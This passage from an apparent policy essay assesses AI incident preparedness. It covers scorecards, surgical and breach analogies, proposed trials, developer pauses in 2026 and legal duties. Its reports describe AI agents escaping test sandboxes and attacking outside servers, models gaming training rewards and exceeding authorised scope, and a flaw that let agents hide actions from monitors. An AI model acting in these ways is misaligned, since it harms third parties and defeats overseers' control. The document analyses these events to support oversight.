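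The researchers accept this point for the GDPR, which covered 219 incidents. They found too little evidence to judge 92.2 per cent of those. But their summary still lists data-protection assessments as absent from 99.6 per cent of incidents. The figure of 90.6 per cent for incidents without continuous monitoring seems to have the same problem. The researchers judged 77.1 per cent of incidents non-compliant with the EU's monitoring duty, so the higher figure apparently includes incidents they could not judge.

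The figure for response plans is the least reliable because the program searched for words about remediation, not for plans. In 57.5 per cent of incidents, somebody recalled, suspended or removed the system. If both percentages cover the same incidents, in at least half of them a company withdrew its system but was counted as having no response plan. Some of those companies probably improvised, but remediation keywords cannot show whether a withdrawal was improvised or rehearsed.

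Mumtaz and colleagues measured how far companies complied with rules, but did not compare how much people lost or how long the harm lasted, so even perfect coding would not have shown whether prepared organisations suffer less harm. No one was breaking the law on monitoring, because the EU's duties for high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply when the study appeared.

The study's evidence applies even less directly to frontier AI. The sample begins almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, and the researchers do not separate frontier models from simpler systems such as hiring software. They also exclude malicious misuse, one of the main dangers that frontier safety frameworks address. The study is still useful for showing how little the public learns after an AI failure.

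### Incidents the public never hears about

A database of public incidents has a deeper problem that better coding could not solve. A prepared company may settle many incidents before any outsider notices, and those incidents never enter the database. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this, and an invented example shows how much it could matter:

| | Prepared companies | Unprepared companies |
|---|---|---|
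| All incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Settled privately | 80 | 20 |
| Publicly known | 20 | 80 |
| Share of the public record | 20% | 80% |

Half of all the incidents happened at unprepared companies, but anyone who counted the public ones would put the share at 80 per cent.

The same effect can hide the benefit of preparation. Suppose an incident that a company settles privately causes $1 million of harm, because staff caught it early, and a public one causes $10 million. The average incident then costs $2.8 million at prepared companies and $8.2 million at unprepared ones, so preparation prevents about two-thirds of the harm. A researcher who saw only the public incidents would find an average of $10 million in both groups and conclude that preparation made no difference.

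The "prepared" companies might instead settle incidents privately because they have better lawyers, who persuade victims to keep quiet. Each incident would then cause $10 million of harm whether or not the public heard about it, and preparation would protect only the company's reputation. The public record would look the same in both situations, with 20 incidents at one group of companies, 80 at the other and an average cost of $10 million in each group. Researchers cannot use statistical adjustment to distinguish the two situations without information about the private incidents.

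Nobody knows how many AI incidents remain private. Even the victims sometimes don't notice an incident, as when Claude models broke into outside systems during tests in early 2026.

### What the scorecards measure

Scorecards grade documents, so missing incidents do not affect them. The non-profit SaferAI produced the most detailed one for developers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied 65 weighted criteria to twelve companies' published frameworks. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

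Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could improve without inventing new practices. The gap between the best combined practice and the median was widest in governance, at 75 per cent against 20 per cent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

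These percentages measure how closely a document matches good practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. They do not estimate safety, so a company scoring 34 per cent is not necessarily twice as safe as one scoring 17 per cent. Stelling and colleagues accept that a framework may not reflect what a company does, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They think current frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their practice than to letting outsiders hold them to account.

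The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded the companies, using weights they chose themselves. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

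Only some of the indicators concern preparation for failure; others cover watermarks, user privacy, military work and a company's position on regulation. One gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey, and the five that answered it took the first five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer surveys, but their answers also give the graders more to credit. The overall grade is therefore a reasonable summary of seven experts' opinions, but it is a poor guide to how a company would handle an incident.

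Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley, came closer to addressing that question in August 2026. It graded five developers on six practices for keeping control of their own models, including containment, monitoring and outside review. La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta* reports overall grades of C+ for OpenAI and Anthropic, D+ for Google, D- for xAI and F for Meta.

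One of the six practices was having a plan to contain a model that tries to evade human control. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian summary of a TechCrunch report, OpenAI did best with three points out of five, while Anthropic and Meta came last. OpenAI had no formal public plan for future incidents, but it earned its points by repeatedly suspending work after safety incidents and describing what it required before restarting. Adler linked the improvement in its score to the Hugging Face attack, after which the company disclosed more about how it isolates misbehaving models. Guidelight graded only public material, so these disclosures helped raise the score.

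Developers reply that their public disclosures don't fully reflect what they do. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company has, and has used, a process for restricting a model's permissions, suspending its work, limiting its distribution or taking it offline. Assodigitale notes that a company without a public plan may still have an internal one. Anthropic's case supports this reply, since the company received a low mark for containment but in July stopped all its cyber tests on the day it began to review them. Companies also have a legitimate reason to keep some details from attackers.

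But the reply also weakens any credit companies claim for their published plans, because if a missing document proves nothing about practice, an impressive one doesn't either. A developer that wants credit for a private plan could let an independent auditor watch an unannounced drill and publish the result.

The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026. The report assesses 24 countries on six dimensions and 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August. The results are not intended as a ranking.

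The countries most often had relatively stable arrangements for updating standards and for monitoring risks (16 of 24 in each case). Around 40 per cent had them for responding to incidents, restoring systems and learning afterwards. Seven had them for sharing information and holding exercises across borders, and only six for reporting incidents and near misses.

That ordering is plausible, since a government can write a standard more easily than it can rehearse an emergency with its neighbours. But the World Internet Conference does not compare these arrangements with the harm each country suffered. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because richer countries were better prepared overall but probably also use more AI and have more journalists to report its failures. Better-prepared countries could easily have more reported incidents as a result.

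All these assessments find more written policy than independent checking. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share ideas about good governance and could therefore share mistakes. The Future of Life Institute divides its section on safety frameworks into the same four parts as SaferAI does. Two of SaferAI's authors contributed to the World Internet Conference's report, and Zeng Yi, one of that report's leaders, was among the institute's seven graders.

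A scorecard would be more convincing if its grades predicted later harm. Anthropic and OpenAI came top in both company rankings of 2026, but their models caused the year's best-documented incidents. This doesn't show that the grades were wrong, because the two companies have some of the most capable models, run dangerous tests and disclose more than most rivals. Mistral may have had fewer incidents because its models can do less, or because it looks for problems less thoroughly. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations.

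### Checklists in surgery

Medical researchers have tested a simple form of preparation on a much larger scale. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Alex Haynes and colleagues studied a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. Before the first cut, for example, the surgical team confirmed the patient's identity and the surgical site, and checked whether the patient had received antibiotics.

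The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of serious complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent. The study had no randomised comparison group, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the improvement. The surgeons also knew researchers were observing them, which may have made them more careful.

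Ontario provided a tougher test of surgical checklists when it required its hospitals, from July 2010, to report publicly how often they used them. The hospitals reported using one in nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (David Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes in the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but either change could have been due to chance.

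This result is compatible with a modest benefit, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. But it rules out anything like the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues found.

The results may differ because Ontario's hospitals had a lower death rate to begin with, or because the earlier study credited the checklist with the effects of other improvements. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that surgical teams had probably not really used the checklist. Ontario's public figures recorded whether staff had ticked the boxes, which they can do without stopping to talk.

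A later Norwegian trial supports the view that use matters. Arvid Haugen and colleagues reported in 2015 that they had trained staff and introduced the checklist to surgical specialties in two hospitals in random order. The complication rate fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent, but the fall in deaths across both hospitals was small enough to be due to chance. The random order makes this better evidence than the 2009 study, although the trial covered only two hospitals.

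A law that requires every AI developer to have a response plan could, like Ontario's reporting rule, produce full compliance on paper and little effect on harm. Developers can adopt a plan without using it, so regulators who want to avoid this result have to observe what staff do, for example by paging the person on duty without notice.

The size of the benefit from surgical checklists does not carry over to AI. Surgeons repeat similar operations thousands of times, and the checklist guards against mistakes they already understand. The closest equivalents in AI are routine checks, such as confirming that a test machine is offline or that an exemption has expired. The surgical studies provide no evidence about whether a company could contain a model that resists being stopped.

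### The cost of data breaches

Computer security is a closer comparison to AI, because the same teams often handle both kinds of incident. The best-known figures come from the annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, which the Ponemon Institute researches and IBM sponsors. The 2022 edition covered 550 organisations that had suffered a breach. Breaches cost an average of $5.92 million where the organisation had no response team and did no testing, and $3.26 million, or 45 per cent less, where it had a team and regularly tested its plan.

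A year later the report compared organisations with high and low levels of planning and testing, and the difference was $1.49 million. The two figures are not directly comparable because the groups had changed, but they show how much the apparent saving depends on which organisations the researchers compare.

IBM sells incident response services, so it benefits commercially from this result. The organisations were also not a random sample, and the researchers estimated costs from interviews and left the very largest breaches out of the main averages. The saving could also come from better backups or having less data to lose, rather than from a tested plan.

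The survey also includes only organisations that had a breach. If preparation stops small intrusions before they become breaches, the breaches at prepared organisations in the sample will be unusually severe, and the survey will understate the benefit of preparation. Better general security at prepared organisations has the opposite effect, making the survey overstate the benefit. The published averages do not show which error is larger.

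The survey is also harder to apply to AI because it measures costs to the breached organisation, such as investigations, legal work and lost customers. When a developer's agents attack another company, much of the harm falls on that company and its users. A response plan could save the developer a lot of money through good legal advice without helping the victims.

Together, the breach surveys make it fairly likely that organisations with tested plans lose less money than those without, but we don't know how much of the difference the plans cause.

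### A study that could answer the question

Outages offer the best opportunity to test properly whether preparation reduces harm, because they happen often and the same failure affects many deployers at once. When Claude goes down, for example, researchers could compare prepared and unprepared companies that depend on it, knowing that both groups faced the same incident.

A trial might recruit 120 companies that rely on the same model and give them all the same programme of a written plan, named deputies, a working fallback and a varied monthly drill. A random draw would decide which 30 start in each quarter. During the second quarter, 60 companies would have started and 60 would still be waiting, so every outage in those months would provide a fair comparison. This is essentially the design of the Norwegian checklist trial. Every company would eventually get the programme, but a hospital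 should start at once and stay outside the comparison.

The researchers would use the developer's own log to list the outages and collect data from all 120 companies for each one, including companies whose customers noticed nothing. This would remove the selection effect, since a company could not drop out of the data by handling an outage well. The researchers should also analyse each company according to its assigned starting date, even if it skips the drills, because companies that skip drills probably differ from the others in ways that affect their losses.

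The outcome has to be harm to customers, with the harm from preparation included:

total harm = harm during outages + harm from drills and needless switches + harm from errors by the fallback

Harm from an outage can be measured in customer-hours, where one customer-hour is one customer unable to complete an essential task for one hour. Consider a company with 1,000 customers and one two-hour outage a year. Without a fallback, it loses 2,000 customer-hours. If it switches to a fallback within 15 minutes, it loses 250, a saving of 1,750. Twelve drills a year that each interrupt the service for five minutes would lose 1,000 customer-hours, leaving a net saving of 750, as long as the fallback makes few errors. In a year without an outage, the company would lose 1,000 customer-hours to drills with no saving to offset them. Errors need a separate measure, because a wrong medical assessment is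 much worse than an hour's wait.

A trial like this could show within a year or two whether preparation helps with outages. Researchers would learn little from it about misuse or unauthorised action, because these are too rare. Suppose an unprepared company has a 2 per cent yearly chance of a severe incident and preparation halves it. Researchers would need about 2,300 company-years in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. With six prepared developers and six unprepared ones, that would take more than 380 years.

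Near misses are the obvious way round this problem, since there are many more of them. Raw counts would mislead, however, because a company that monitors its systems well will find and report more. Investigators could correct for this by planting harmless test events and seeing how many the staff notice:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses reported | 80 | 30 |
| Planted events noticed | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
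| Estimated true number of near misses | 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 | 30 ÷ 0.2 = 150 |

Company A reports more than twice as many near misses but probably has fewer. Correcting the counts with planted events works only if those events are about as easy to notice as real ones, so the investigators would need to vary them and keep the dates secret. They could then estimate what share of dangerous events harmed someone, which addresses the question more directly than the number of incidents alone.

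Companies will not hand over such data if it might embarrass them or lead to legal action. Aviation has dealt with this since 1976 through a confidential reporting system run by NASA. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Only six of 24 countries have stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, which suggests that AI has little to match this system.

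An independent body could test whether preparation reduces harm at frontier developers by collecting confidential near-miss data as developers adopt the same measure at different times. The measure might be a 30-minute pause rule like OpenAI's. The main outcome, fixed in advance, would be the time from the first available warning to containment. Investigators would also count the outside systems affected and the needless pauses. Comparing each developer with itself before and after adoption would account for lasting differences between companies, and a comparison with developers that had not yet adopted the rule would show how much response times were changing anyway. With about a dozen developers, the study could detect only a large effect, such as a fall in containment time from days to hours.

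## Do arrangements survive competition and improve after failures?

Researchers can compare developers before and after they adopt a pause rule only if the developers keep it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the best-known such rule, its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Yet that year both Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily stopped valuable work for safety reasons. So the companies' written promises don't reliably predict what they do under pressure, and sometimes the companies do more than they promised.

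### From a promise to pause to a list of goals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set safeguards for each level of model capability and committed the company to pausing if its models' capabilities advanced beyond the safeguards in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to write procedures for scenarios such as a pause in training, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe weakness in a model already in use. It also promised to run exercises to make sure it was ready for them. Few developers had promised to test a plan as well as write one. But outsiders could hardly check whether Anthropic kept this promise, because the policy set no date or frequency for the exercises and did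 not require the company to publish the results.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stop alone, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. This argument has some merit, because a pause by one of several equal developers delays dangerous capabilities very little.

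If every developer promises to pause only when it has a significant lead, at most one can meet that condition at a time. In a close race none does, so none would pause when they are most tempted to cut corners. Whether a company has a significant lead is also a matter of judgement, since it can always point to what a rival may be about to release. An auditor could check whether a safeguard exists much more easily than whether a company is far enough ahead.

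Little of the exercise promise appears in what Anthropic now publishes. Its *Transparency Hub*, last updated in July 2026, describes two documents. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and sets out what the company considers best practice. The Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025, addresses California's Senate Bill 53 and other legal requirements. It covers how Anthropic responds to safety incidents, so those procedures have some legal force.

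Incident rehearsals are harder to find. Since February, Anthropic has put its dated commitments in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, and none of the public goals, in May or in October, is to rehearse an incident. Exercises may well continue, since Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap and calls it a list of some of its highest priorities, but the roadmap gives outsiders no date by which to expect one.

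The roadmap is still useful evidence of what happens to promises over time, because it includes a log of every change. Anthropic's 5 May version had seven goals. By 19 October, the company considered two complete and a third broadly achieved, had retired one, and was still working on three. It had also added two goals on public policy.

One completed goal was to build an automated system that attacks Anthropic's safeguards better than the outsiders the company pays to find weaknesses. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons on the company's biological weapons filters, more than two months before the deadline. Ten days before the first phase of another project was due, Anthropic postponed that deadline by four and a half months to free staff for more urgent security work.

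The retired goal included a regular check that training data agreed with Claude's constitution, the document describing how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Anthropic stopped running the check routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. This may be sensible, but a broken check can also find nothing, as Anthropic learned from its failed training-data filters. Planting a few known violations would show whether the check works.

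Anthropic says it will try not to make goals less ambitious just because it cannot achieve them. The log lets outsiders see when it moves or drops a goal, which is better than quietly rewriting a policy. However, Anthropic alone decides whether it has met a goal.

### What made the companies stop

The restraint of 2026 took several forms:

| Restraint | What prompted it | Advance trigger | How it ended |
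|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards three days of training, February | Signs that the model was gaming its rewards | None mentioned | Training resumed from an earlier copy, with changed tasks |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks for about a month, April | Faults appeared faster than staff could fix them | None mentioned | Each repaired task had to pass a new review |
| Anthropic halts cyber evaluations, July | OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's own review | None mentioned | Evaluations resumed with new monitoring and isolation |
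| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, August | The Hugging Face attack and early results for Astra | A capability threshold played a part | Work resumed in stages |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A research model reached the internet | The 30-minute rule covered only the run itself | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Not known | No October release |

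The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company's 2025 Preparedness Framework already required it to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the August announcement does not present the pause as an application of this requirement.

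OpenAI describes the pause as putting into action its commitment to slow or stop work that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. That commitment includes no measurable condition for acting. The August decision therefore looks like a judgement influenced by a threshold, rather than an automatic trigger that left managers no choice. The pause applied only to the latest models intended for release, and some smaller-scale training continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time that OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns.

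The September incident came closer to testing a trigger. OpenAI had announced in August that its monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and its 30-minute pause rule was already in place. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the shutdown failed.

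If the alert reached a person immediately, the run should have ended about two hours earlier under the 30-minute rule. OpenAI still responded faster than on 19 July, when more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first shutdowns. Its monitoring had clearly improved, but its ability to act on alerts had improved less.

The rule required a pause only in the activity that had raised the alert. OpenAI also stopped other training of its most capable models, which seems to have been a decision made at the time. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements made after July had been insufficient.

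The shelved release is the hardest case to judge because its significance depends on when OpenAI set the pass mark. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal safety tests. This would be the best example of an advance trigger surviving commercial pressure if the company had fixed a pass mark before those tests. If managers decided only after seeing the results, the decision would still show costly restraint, but it would be weaker evidence of what they would do next time.

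### How the September pause ended

Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI did not announce the restart until about three weeks later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

Before restarting model training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and some misconfigured services. They escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

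This was a much better basis for a restart than in July, when staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about and agents were back online within about a day. But OpenAI claimed only that its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitoring detecting them. Agents might still have a difficult way online, or an easy one that the monitoring would detect. In the second case, safety depends on someone stopping the agents after the alert, which is what went wrong in September. The Tribune mentions improvements to the shutdown system but gives no trial results. The most useful measure would be the time from alert to complete stop in an unannounced drill.

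### Do these pauses answer the competition argument?

OpenAI's August measures and Anthropic's decisions of February and April count against the strongest form of the argument about competition, that no developer will stop voluntarily while its rivals continue. OpenAI says its measures brought great cost and delays to its frontier research. Anthropic's decisions are better evidence of restraint without public pressure, because they came before the summer's incidents. However, outsiders know about them mainly from Anthropic's own account in August, and a company is more likely to publicise the times it stopped than the times it carried on.

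The pauses in August and September are less conclusive because both followed an incident that threatened OpenAI's reputation. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, said OpenAI was preparing to go public at a possible valuation of $1 trillion. Another attack by its agents could have cost investors far more than losing two weeks of training. Anthropic was also pausing work in August, so OpenAI risked losing less ground to it.

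The pauses were also short. Anthropic's old pledge would have applied for as long as safeguards were inadequate, which could have been many months. Nobody has yet seen a leading developer stop for that long while a close rival continued.

Permanent safeguards may be a better test of commitment than pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses extra computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of the work it watches. Suppose that all the computing in a training run needs this monitoring and the company adds no computers:

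10 weeks × 1.2 = 12 weeks

Monitoring therefore delays a ten-week run by two weeks, as long as the August pause, and does so on every run. Companies don't announce it when a manager reduces the monitoring from 20 to 10 per cent. A company that wanted this safeguard to last could publish the share of its runs that it monitors and have an auditor confirm the figure.

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that they cannot solve the competition problem alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development across laboratories and countries. Anthropic also wants the industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable way to do this as soon as possible. Verification matters because a developer will be reluctant to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals have done the same.

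### How a company should learn from an incident

A good review begins by finding out what people knew and why their actions made sense to them. *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (Allspaw, 2012) describes how the online marketplace Etsy did this. Engineers whose actions had contributed to an accident described in detail what they did, saw, expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. Engineers who expect punishment will leave out the details that reviewers most need. Reviewers also have to avoid judging with hindsight, since a warning that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of hundreds that week.

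People are still responsible for repairs after a blameless investigation. Each correction needs one named owner and a deadline, because a task assigned to a whole department can easily go undone. Someone other than the owner should then recreate the conditions of the failure to test the correction. An outsider should check both the explanation of the failure and the retest, since the company has an interest in concluding that the problem is solved.

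Reviewers at the invented developer from earlier sections found that its list of safety-critical customers omitted hospitals that buy the triage assistant through a software supplier. A correction that makes the customer manager responsible for adding every such hospital within 30 days is better than one that says "improve customer communication." Two weeks later, an auditor chooses five hospitals at random, and staff have ten minutes to reach all of them in an unannounced drill. The correction stays open if they reach only three.

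Reviewers also have to decide how general a correction should be. Closing the route a model used to reach the internet prevents an exact repetition. Ensuring that staff can stop any run within 30 minutes would also help if a model used a route that nobody has found yet.

A company can also turn past failures into permanent tests. OpenAI did this after pausing internal use of a new long-running model. The model had taken steps that each looked acceptable but together could produce a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions and created new evaluations from the incidents. Such tests are good at preventing old problems from returning, but a model that passes them may fail in other ways.

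### OpenAI's reforms

By these standards, OpenAI's response after July was thorough on technical causes but weaker on human ones. Its public account does not blame individual responders, but it leaves out why they let the test continue on 27 June. An internal review may have recorded their reasons.

Responsibility should be clearer, because OpenAI is centralising its incident response and settling who may stop or restart a run. It now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Other corrections are less definite. For example, OpenAI wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, but describes this as an end goal and gives no date.

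Events in September put these reforms to an unplanned second test, which they partly passed. OpenAI also widened its search for older failures. By 1 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents and was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The number of organisations reflects how thoroughly OpenAI searched as well as how many failures occurred.

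OpenAI dispersed its risk assessment while centralising incident response. CTech cites a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the dangers of its models, days after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives a reasonable defence of the change. A central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, and moving biological and cyber specialists into engineering teams puts them closer to the systems they assess.

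This change could make assessments better but less independent. A specialist whose manager is responsible for launching a model may find it harder to say that the launch should wait. Separating risk owners from the people who challenge them, as Campos and colleagues do, would address this, provided someone outside the engineering teams can still require a stop. The change also shows how easily a company can rearrange the bodies that its safety policies depend on.

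### Anthropic's changes of 31 August

Anthropic divided its July incidents into a failure of security and two problems with the models' behaviour. To correct the security failure, it added a classifier that monitors evaluations as they happen. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks while it built a similar tool for them. At the end of August, some were still paused, awaiting manual review.

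Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept a set of rules:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and partners verify this before each evaluation.
- Before a series of tests begins, partners have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close human supervision.
- Partners confirm that each task has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it.
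- The instructions tell the model what it may not do, instead of making claims about the environment that could turn out to be false.
- A monitor that knows the permitted scope ends any test that goes beyond it.

Some of these rules draw on another company's failure. Many of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed before attacking Hugging Face had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic's review. This is strong evidence that publishing an incident can help other developers, even when the company that had it gains little from the publicity.

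Anthropic suspected that training tasks which reward cheating had contributed to the models' recklessness, so it tested this by training a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Few industries can recreate the suspected cause of an accident so directly. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can produce such behaviour, but Anthropic does not claim that they were the only cause of its incidents.

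The same announcement described the security programme that reassigned about 150 engineers in the spring, but that programme began before the July incidents and was not a response to them. It was well designed, because each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had returned by early summer. However, it did not cover third-party evaluations, where the July incidents happened. A company can complete every correction it planned and still omit the most important one, which is a good reason to let outsiders help decide what needs correcting.

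### What the law requires before an incident

Legal duties are harder to abandon than voluntary commitments, but most of them concern documents. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signatories write a safety and security framework, assign responsibility for severe risks and arrange to report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

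Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They normally have 15 days to report such an incident to the state. The law does not prevent a developer from weakening its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline.

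| Instrument | Plan | Test | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Framework, responsibilities and incident reporting | Evaluations of models and their security, but no drill of a shutdown or recovery | The EU's AI Office receives the documents; the public may see summaries |
| California SB 53 | Published framework that covers incident response | No drill | The public can read the framework; the state receives incident reports |
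| New York RAISE Act | Published framework similar to California's | No drill | The public can read the framework; the state receives incident reports |

Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028, and their value will depend on what the auditors examine. Auditors can find broken promises by comparing a company's policy with its meeting records, but that comparison would probably have missed the September shutdown fault. They could find that fault in an afternoon by watching staff stop a test run.

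The reporting duties also have gaps. Most of California's categories of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has become real. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An attack on another company's servers that injures nobody may not fit any category. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal evaluation, shows the need for better information-sharing requirements. The public learned of OpenAI's role within a day of the company discovering it, but a less forthcoming developer might not have disclosed its role at all.

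### Auditors and evaluators by agreement

In September 2026 six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to the Associated Press, the companies would "self-police". No court can enforce the accord, so the main pressure to comply is the embarrassment of breaking a public promise. An auditor could still be useful, but if the auditor reports only to the company's board, everyone else would have to rely on the company's word.

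Embedded evaluators would go further. They are independent researchers who work inside a developer, with deeper access to its models and internal information than ordinary outside testers. Anthropic committed to the idea in September, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to match it. Anthropic's roadmap now includes a proposal, due on 15 December, on how governments could support them, including who pays them and what protects their independence.

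CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot that METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each organisation sent one researcher, who could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. That two people found this in three weeks is a good argument for giving more external evaluators access.

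The pilot was less successful at informing the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The evaluators expect more openness in future. Companies worry that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, but this is a better reason to restrict technical details than to withhold test results.

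OpenAI told the evaluators that it had repaired all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood had not verified this. A follow-up visit to repeat the original tests would show whether the repairs had worked, and a future agreement could include one from the start. The agreement could also let the evaluators trigger an alert without warning, time how long staff take to stop a run, and publish that time without the company's consent.
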